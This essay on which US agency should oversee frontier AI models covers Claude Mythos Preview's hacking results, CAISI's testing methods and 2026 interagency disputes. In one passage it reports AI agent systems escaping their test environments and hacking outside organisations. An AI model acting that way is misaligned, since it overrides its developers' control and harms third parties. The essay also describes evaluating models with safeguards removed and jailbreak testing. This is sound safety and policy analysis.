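# Which government agency should lead oversight of frontier AI models

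## What overseeing a frontier AI model involves, and who could do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, mostly American ones, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Governments have begun to test these models themselves, often before the developer releases them to customers. They have not agreed on which part of government should be in charge of this testing or what should happen after a worrying result.

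No US statute settles which agency should lead oversight of frontier AI models. Congress has debated general AI legislation but passed none. In *‘It feels like early COVID’*, CNN reporter Hadas Gold found little consensus inside the White House in late summer 2026 about who was responsible for AI oversight. The Treasury, the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the White House's own cybersecurity office each had part of the work. Administration officials defended the arrangement by saying that the technology affects so many industries. Gold points out that people who test AI models have no equivalent to the established laws and protocols for handling dangerous viruses or radioactive material.

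### The model that made the question urgent

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and every major web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in many firewalls, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated testing tools had hit five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws together so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The model did nearly all of this without human steering.

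Anthropic gave a group of large technology and finance companies access to the model, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and patch their own weak points before similarly capable models became more widely available.

A company has an interest in making its product sound formidable, so it matters that a government body tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the results from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government. The institute used "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden token. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which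 it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given network access, and declined to say how it would do against well-defended ones. That finding is narrower than "too dangerous to release", but it was still bad news for anyone responsible for a lot of old software, including banks.

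On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks at the Treasury at short notice, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Regulators class all the banks summoned as systemically important, meaning that their stability matters to the whole financial system. Anthropic's security team had described a browser flaw that would let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Bank supervisors can recognize that risk without a theory of AI. Regulators already make banks hold capital against operational risks, including cyberattacks, lawsuits and rogue employees. The Bank of Canada met Canadian lenders the same week, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting.

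Spy agencies became involved because finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing a system and breaking into it. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and codebreaking agency, has an interest in both. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview, even though the Defense Department had moved in February to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk". The department had done so after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model, but most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws.

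When asked about the bankers' meeting, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", but he did not say which officials.

### Four different jobs

"Leading oversight" can mean at least four things, and a different agency could lead on each, so much of the argument over who should lead is confused.

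Measuring a model means finding out what it can do. This requires access to the model, difficult tests and people who can interpret the results. It does not give the agency doing it power over anyone. The British institute measured Mythos Preview, published the figures and advised organisations to install their security updates, but Anthropic still decided who could use the model.

Someone also has to set the threshold at which a capability counts as dangerous, because test results alone don't determine it. A model might complete a break-in on an undefended network three times in ten, or once in ten, or three times in ten against a defended network. Deciding which of these results make it dangerous is partly a technical question and partly a judgement about how much risk a country should accept. Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump in June 2026 and published in the Federal Register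 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives this judgement on cyber capabilities to the director of the NSA, although the NSA shares the work of building the tests with two other bodies.

The next step is to decide on release or access. This is seldom a yes-or-no decision, because a developer can release a model to everyone, to chosen customers, after a delay, or with filters that block some requests. As of October 2026, Anthropic offered its strongest cyber capabilities to security professionals through a programme with three tiers of access, which the company designed itself. Whether a government should make the final decision instead is a separate question from who runs the tests, and *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, treats it separately. The institute expects that government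 testers and developers will sometimes disagree about how serious a flaw is or how best to fix it. Someone must then settle the disagreement, since better tests will not always do so.

To enforce a decision when a company objects, an agency needs a law that carries a penalty. The June order states that it authorises no mandatory licence or permit for new models, so an official who wants to stop a release has to use a power that Congress wrote for some other purpose. The Brennan Center notes that only Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test and license advanced models.

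Agencies can also hold a consultative role, which lets them give advice but not vote on or veto a decision. In a dispute between departments, this gives them much less influence than the term suggests.

### The American candidates

Almost every body in contention already had another job, and its powers fit that job.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury manages the government's finances, administers economic sanctions and looks after the security of the financial sector. Its *Roles and Responsibilities of the Sector Risk Management Agency* (2024) describes the security role as coordinating, advising and passing on threat information, while independent regulators regulate the firms. The Treasury has stronger powers in other areas, such as chairing the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies for national security risks. But an AI developer can release a model without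 any foreign investor being involved.

The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence, leads the government's work on codes, and protects military and other national security systems from attack. It is part of both the Defense Department (which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) and the intelligence community. It works with private companies as partners but does not regulate them.

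The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian networks. It can issue binding directives on the security of civilian federal systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It offers tools and services to hospitals, utilities and other private operators.

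The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton since summer 2026, oversees the 18 organisations of the intelligence community, manages their main budget and is the President's principal adviser on intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024) lists the office's chief legal powers, which cover what the agencies collect, how they spend money and how they protect their sources. These powers do not extend to private AI developers.

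The National Cyber Director (Sean Cairncross in 2026) is the President's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and works in the White House. Devin DeBacker (2021) found in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight of the National Cyber Director* that the statute gives the director no significant legal authority. The director can review an agency's cybersecurity budget and recommend changes but cannot force them. But because the Senate confirms the director, the President may delegate presidential powers to the post, which the law does not allow for most White House aides. On DeBacker's reading, the director's power therefore depends on how strong the President of the day wants the job to be.

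The Commerce Department has two very different arms that are relevant here. One is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, took a new name in autumn 2026. Unlike the other candidates, CAISI tests AI systems as its ordinary work. It does this through voluntary agreements with developers and has no power to compel anyone.

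The other arm is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of "dual-use" goods and technology, those with both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from a 2018 statute that is broad and has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The bureau can tell a company which foreigners may have a technology, and it used that power on Anthropic in June 2026. The Commerce Department therefore has separate offices for testing models and restricting them, both under one secretary.

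| Body | Where it sits | Whom its existing powers bind | Oversight task nearest its ordinary work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treasury | Cabinet department | Targets of sanctions; parties to foreign investments | Enforcing, mostly in finance |
| NSA | Defense Department | No private AI developer | Measuring cyber capabilities |
| CISA | Homeland Security Department | Civilian federal agencies | None directly; it helps network owners protect themselves |
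| Director of National Intelligence | Head of the intelligence community | Intelligence agencies | Measuring, by pooling what the agencies know |
| National Cyber Director | White House | Nobody, unless the President delegates power | Advising on the decision |
| CAISI | Commerce Department, inside NIST | Nobody | Measuring |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce Department | Exporters of controlled technology | Enforcing |

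### Five tests for a lead agency

The same few considerations recur in arguments for and against these bodies. It helps to consider them separately, because a body's strength on one often causes its weakness on another.

Technical expertise is usually the first requirement raised. An agency needs people who can design tests that are hard enough for a strong model and can tell a real failure from a flaw in the test. Tom Uren observes in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026) that no single agency has all of the knowledge, and the government's own practice supports him. When NIST set up a taskforce on the national security risks of AI, it drew on the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

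Legal authority concerns whether the body can require anything of a developer, and under which law. Voluntary access works as long as the developer wants to cooperate, but the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

The overseer has to be independent of both industry and politics. The Brennan Center worries about developers who have donated to the President or to projects connected with him, and who can take their complaints about a regulator straight to him. A government could also use safety powers to punish a company it dislikes. A federal judge found that the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. After that, any testing body inside the Defense Department would have some trouble persuading Anthropic that a bad test result wasn't meant as punishment.

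Openness to public scrutiny means that Congress, outside scientists and the press can check the work. The British institute said how many attempts it ran and what its simulation left out, so readers can judge how far to rely on its "3 of 10" result. They couldn't do that if the testing were classified. The National Cyber Director's office does poorly here too, since DeBacker concludes that it is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, though. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Gold interviewed, gives the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Only a government can measure that adequately, and it couldn't reasonably publish the questions.

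The last test is the range of risks an agency can cover. Mythos Preview made hacking the most discussed AI risk in Washington, and the June order is mainly about cybersecurity. Developers also worry that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Another risk is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's direction. This has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a system of several AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked into another organisation, and Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents.

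The NSA is strong on some criteria and weak on others. It has about as strong a claim to cyber expertise as any body in the American government, and Uren thinks the intelligence agencies should obviously be involved in assessing models. But biological and chemical weapons are not the NSA's field, and a model could pass every cyber test the agency has and still be able to help a novice grow a pathogen. This gap in expertise is one reason Uren would not put the intelligence community in charge of all the work. The NSA also does badly on openness, which would be hard to change because much of what it knows about attacking and defending networks is valuable only while it stays secret. Some of the people Gold spoke to thought that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate testing even for those taking part in it.

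## The Commerce Department's testing centre

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created through a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the institute in 2024.

### The division of labour in the 2024 memorandum

In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, issued that October, President Biden (2024) made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers and told it to lead all testing that didn't require classified information, except for nuclear risks. Other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields.

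| Body | Task under the memorandum | Kind of testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Institute | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; models that act autonomously | Unclassified |
| NSA | Whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations | Classified |
| Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological risks; a pilot facility for chemical and biological tests | Both |
| Homeland Security Department | Threat information and advice for chemical and biological tests; CISA applies the institute's guidance | Supporting role |

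An agency that tested a model had to send the institute its results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously harm the public, the institute would tell the developer and pass on the government's recommendations, so a company would deal with one civilian office even when the worrying result had come from the NSA. The institute also had to report to the President at least once a year on what it had found, whether the developers' fixes had worked, and whether the tests themselves were adequate.

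Agencies stayed responsible for evaluating the models they wanted to buy, or to use for national security. Nobody received authority to stop a release. The instruction to test at least two frontier models within 180 days was "subject to private sector cooperation".

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI. Its new list of tasks, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, still included testing, with much of it directed at foreign AI. CAISI would assess "adversary" AI systems as well as American ones, look for backdoors in them and follow international competition. It would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Axios had reported that the centre would probably turn from AI safety to AI acceleration, but the centre continued to test models.

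### How CAISI tests a model

Few of CAISI's tests of American models are public. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page evaluation of a Chinese model, shows the testing method most clearly and also gives results for several American models.

CAISI tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements, which also cover tests after release and joint research. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says that CAISI and Microsoft will also assess the safeguards on Microsoft's models. CAISI needed no agreement to test GLM-5.2 because the model is open-weight, meaning that Z.ai published its trained parameters for anyone to download. CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on servers it rented, without sending any questions to Z.ai.

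CAISI reaches closed American models through the developer's cloud service, much as a business customer would. But for the capability tests, it used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards turned off. These safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what goes in and out of the model. With them on, a test of hacking ability would partly measure how well the safeguards work. The models could still refuse requests as they had learned to in training, so the scores may still understate what they can do.

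CAISI then puts the model into a test environment. Exam questions need only a prompt and an answer key, but for hacking and programming CAISI runs the model as an agent, which can use tools on a computer, read the results and try again until its budget runs out. In ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, the model receives a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch for the flaw. It must use these to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws, each with 16 possible achievements, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. The score is the percentage of achievements reached.

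A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers handled it badly. Evaluators call the attempt to draw out a model's full ability "elicitation". CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommends, with reasoning set to maximum, and repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that its copy of the model worked. For the mathematics tests, it also used a prompt from Z.ai, because scores fell by 5–10% without it.

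CAISI capped each ExploitBench task at 300 messages from the model, which keeps the comparison fair, but a patient attacker might get further. It also did not remove the model's trained refusals, though anyone with the weights can do so. The 2024 memorandum had set a higher standard for the Energy Department's nuclear tests, in which testers were to retrain a model, when appropriate, to see whether that made it more capable.

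To compare models across many tests, CAISI borrows item response theory from research on exams, where it separates the ability of the students from the difficulty of the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of results, which covered 35 models and 15 benchmarks for the overall scale. On the published scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task. In May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro that put GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek's model at 800. That gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek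 V4 Pro solves half the time.

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model from the previous December. A single ability score can hide a model that is unusually good at one thing, so it helps that CAISI fits a separate scale for hacking. There GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months old. The individual scores, in per cent, show where the differences lie:

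| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known flaws) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
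| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

These models now get similar scores on the science and mathematics exams, but their PortBench scores differ. PortBench is also the only test in the table that CAISI built itself and has not published, so developers are unlikely to have trained their models on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

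CAISI had found the same pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The developer's own figures made the model look about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI measured a gap of about eight months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones where the Chinese model did badly. A government that relied on the developer's figures would have underestimated the gap by about six months, which is a long time in this field.

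The last tests of GLM-5.2 covered its safeguards. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a refusal. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The biology test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct, so it can't show how much the answers would help a would-be poisoner.

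Testing of an unreleased model ends with a report to the developer. Under the 2024 memorandum, the institute was to give its findings and suggested fixes to the company, the President's national security adviser and other agencies before release. Once an open-weight model like GLM-5.2 is released, the report can only warn users and defenders, because nobody can recall the weights.

### CAISI in 2026

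In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, as director of CAISI. Axios reported that he was out after four days. Chris Fall replaced him.

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the President's AI action plan. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Fall said the agreements would help CAISI expand its work.

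A few days later the announcement disappeared from the agency's website. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with an executive order the President was about to sign. The White House also told CAISI to step back and stop communicating with the public, and barred it from meetings with other agencies. This was strange, because CAISI held the government's testing agreements and the government was designing a testing programme at the time.

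The order President Trump signed on 2 June put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the new cyber benchmarks and left CAISI with a consultative role. A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing models internally. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

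The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. When the newspaper asked about it, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the President's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort", which doesn't explain the pause in publishing.

The security argument has some merit. Any reader of the GLM-5.2 report can learn which free model won't refuse to help build an attack. But a hacker could find that out in an afternoon by trying the model, while a hospital's IT department probably wouldn't try it. The reports contain scores and descriptions of tests, not working attacks, and CAISI already withholds the contents of its most sensitive tests. The concern is more serious for an unreleased model, because a report could reveal a new capability before anyone had prepared for it.

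Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. In the letter, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he accepts that the NSA's expertise is critical for finding the national security risks in leading models, but asks the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", to publish. His reasons, which have little to do with overseeing American companies, are that open findings help other researchers and developers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

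Publication resumed about five weeks after the reported instruction, when NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute, followed on 23 July. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 only a week earlier.

In between, CAISI lost another director when Fall resigned after three months. Collins (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. In August Representative Ro Khanna of California wrote to Lutnick to ask why the centre had no permanent head. The director of NIST has since filled the post on an acting basis.

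On 29 September the President signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and CAISI's name changed to match. More importantly, the news site The Information reported on 12 October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

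In the same story, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI six months earlier, which would have been around April. If so, Cairncross was already one of its managers when he helped to halt its reports in June, and Budd's letter went to the two people who were supposed to be running the centre.

On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Some critics feared that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought that being close to the President might bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

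The Associated Press also wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but this was an overstatement. In early December, NIST's list of CAISI releases included the two July evaluations, a page on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The latest item was a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

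The public still has no assessment of an American model in its own right. Since the change of name in 2025, the models that CAISI has publicly evaluated by name have been Chinese, beginning with DeepSeek's that September, with American models included for comparison. This gap existed before June, so the pause did not create it.

### The case for Commerce

CAISI's most concrete advantage is the agreements it had with five of the leading American developers by May 2026. Another agency would have to negotiate its own. According to Gold, much of the industry regards CAISI as its natural point of contact in government. But Meta was not among the five, and one of its systems later broke into an outside network.

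CAISI also has staff who do this work every day. Some officials want to route testing through the NSA or build a centre run by the intelligence agencies, but others told Gold that only CAISI has the right people for the job. The published reports support them, at least on skill. CAISI's staff evidently know how evaluations go wrong, because they check their setup against the developer's scores, choose the tests in advance and keep one test secret so that nobody can train on it.

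CAISI publishes most of its methods, including its formulas, error margins and token budgets, so outsiders can find mistakes. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited public comment on CAISI's draft advice for other testers. This openness sometimes exposes discrepancies. The joint report on Kimi K3 gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report from the week before gives 21%, so readers can see that a difference of a few points means little.

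CAISI is a civilian body, and it can share work with allies. In the Kimi K3 evaluation, the British and American testers used the same 32-step simulated company network that the British institute had used to test Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

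UK AISI and CAISI published these results four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights, so defenders had some warning. An intelligence agency could also share results with British colleagues, as it constantly does in other fields, but it would find it harder to publish them within a week.

### The case against Commerce

The Associated Press compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then sets safety standards. CAISI runs tests and publishes some of the data, but it has no power over developers, so it cannot set safety standards for them.

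In principle, the department's export control bureau could act on CAISI's results, but this would change the terms on which developers cooperate. A company gives CAISI a model with its safeguards off because the worst it can expect is an unwelcome report. If the test could lead to a ban, companies would have good reason to refuse, and CAISI would lose access unless Congress made testing compulsory.

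Federal purchasing offers a gentler form of pressure. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, evaluate AI before agencies buy it. Losing government customers would hurt a developer, but it wouldn't keep a dangerous model off the open market.

A second objection is that Commerce exists partly to promote American business. CAISI's task list includes defending American technology against foreign regulation, yet the same office is supposed to find faults in that technology. Its published work gives some reason to trust it. The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation reports that the Chinese model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven tests, a result that a promoter of American AI would not want to publish. Still, every published comparison has put American models ahead on capability. That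 is probably accurate, but it means nobody outside government has seen how CAISI writes about an American model that has failed.

CAISI's small size limits what it can take on. Gold put its staff at roughly 30 in August, and the Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the President's AI action plan. Congress could fix this shortfall fairly easily.

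CAISI's lack of access to secrets is harder to fix with money. CAISI can test whether a model attacks a simulated network, but the NSA knows which methods hostile states are using and which defences have already failed. The 2024 memorandum left the classified tests to the agencies that held the secrets and had them send CAISI the results. Budd's proposal that CAISI and the NSA work together is similar. It depends on the agencies talking to each other, but in 2026 the White House kept CAISI out of the meetings.

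The move towards the White House adds an objection that would have made little sense in 2024. A lead agency should have a head whom Congress can question, but CAISI has an acting director at NIST, a secretary who reportedly invited two White House officials to help run it, and staff who answer informally to the White House. If its results go to Cairncross's office, the public may also be unable to obtain them through records requests, because DeBacker reads the law as exempting that office. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told the Associated Press that the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy. CAISI still has the experts, but it is much less clear who decides what they may test and publish.

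## The proposal to put model testing in the intelligence agencies

A few days after CAISI announced its new testing agreements in May 2026, it emerged that White House officials wanted to give much of the same work to the spy agencies. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in the *Washington Post* article *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* that the administration was "sharply split" over the plan, and one source called the dispute a "knife fight".

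The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large centre for evaluating new models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), according to passages of the Post's report reproduced in MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026). Commerce Department officials opposed it, saying CAISI had already built a robust evaluation system and hired AI experts with advanced degrees. They also argued that moving testing to the intelligence agencies would drive companies away from voluntary cooperation, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The national security officials replied that, before release, spy agencies should examine any model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. A third group of aides wanted as little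 regulation as possible.

The officials were also arguing over whether testing should be mandatory. One source told the Post that some people in the intelligence community thought it needed to be, and the newspaper expected the intelligence agencies to scrutinise models more closely than a department that promotes American industry would. But moving the testing there would not have made it mandatory, because the centre would have depended on the companies' consent, as CAISI does.

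Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have early access to the most capable hacking tools, and that Commerce should have a role too (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). About a week later, sources told Nextgov/FCW that the NSA might handle classified testing under a coming executive order (*Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model*, 2026). The order the President signed in June did not create the ODNI centre, but it let the NSA's director decide which models count as covered frontier models. In October the President put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of an AI task force.

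ODNI was an odd choice to host a testing centre because it coordinates the intelligence agencies and does little hacking or codebreaking itself. The centre would have had to borrow or hire most of its experts. The Cipher Brief criticises an earlier reorganisation, "ODNI 2.0", for gutting the office's own work on combining cyber threat intelligence. In *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (July 2026), Curlee and Feinberg argued that the office had become less effective, less rigorous and less politically neutral. The case for the plan therefore rests mostly on the NSA.

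### What the NSA would bring

The British test of Claude Mythos Preview did not show how the model would perform against a well-defended network. The NSA could test this because it is responsible for protecting some of the best-defended networks in the world.

By June, American intelligence agencies had tried Mythos on highly secure government systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. An unnamed official then told the news agency that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time.

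The two accounts describe very different levels of danger. A list of weak points helps an attacker, but the defences behind each one may still stop the attack. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate. A civilian centre could not have run this test without access to the classified systems, and it's hard to think of a more relevant test.

The NSA also knows what skilled hackers could do before the model existed. Bloomberg reported that the agency tested Mythos on Microsoft software, compared it with its other tools, and was impressed by its speed and efficiency (Curry, 2026, *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). This comparison is more useful than a benchmark score. If the agency's existing tools would find a flaw as quickly as Mythos does, the model hasn't changed much for a well-equipped state, though it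 may have changed a lot for a criminal who had no such tools.

CAISI also can't get knowledge of foreign networks from public sources. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA was evaluating how well Mythos identifies weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, and was also testing the defences of American military networks.

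Another argument for putting testing in the intelligence agencies is the NSA's expertise in codebreaking. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and CAISI during 2026 that their models were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The developers had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. An official who has to judge whether an unfinished proof threatens the banking system needs to work with codebreakers, and the NSA employs many of them.

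The agency can also keep dangerous test results secret, because it has secure buildings and networks and staff with security clearances. Secrecy matters because the results of a good hacking evaluation can serve as instructions for attacking real software. In his June letter, Senator Budd (2026) also wants the NSA's expertise on other dangers, including theft of the technology by foreign adversaries and attempts by foreign states to poison the data that American systems use.

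Intelligence would also be useful for checking safeguards. Uren cites a Google report on hackers and state-backed groups that use automated sign-ups and relays to get anonymous access to the best models, sometimes through a chain of free trials. A laboratory test can show that a model refuses a malicious request, but somebody has to watch the attackers to learn whether they are getting around the refusals in practice. Uren thinks the government should work with the companies to do this.

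VandeHei goes further and writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the technical skill and personnel to attack top models to find their weaknesses. That is too strong, since CAISI also does this work competently. The NSA does have more people, although most of the tens of thousands at its headquarters have other jobs.

### Secrecy

Suppose the NSA finds that a new model can carry out a certain kind of attack. The agency may classify the finding because it uses that attack itself, or because the attack works on a military network. Most of the engineers who could train the model not to carry out the attack have no security clearance. The NSA can then tell them that their model did badly, but not what it did, so they have to guess what to fix.

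A company also can't challenge a result it isn't shown. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complains that a developer can decline the June order's testing programme but not the NSA's label, which comes from a classified benchmark. In *Noteworthy* (2026), a Center for a New American Security commentary on the order, James Sanders calls the classification unusual. He writes that evaluators often keep their questions secret but routinely publish their methods and results, including for cyber risks. He grants that secrecy gives officials more room to adjust a threshold as models improve. The public then has to trust that they adjust it for good reasons.

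One answer is to have outsiders with security clearances check the NSA's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody qualified to catch a mistake. It suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for funding. However, they do depend on the government, and much of their money comes from the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs. They would probably catch technical errors, but I expect they would be less reliable when the agency badly wanted a particular answer.

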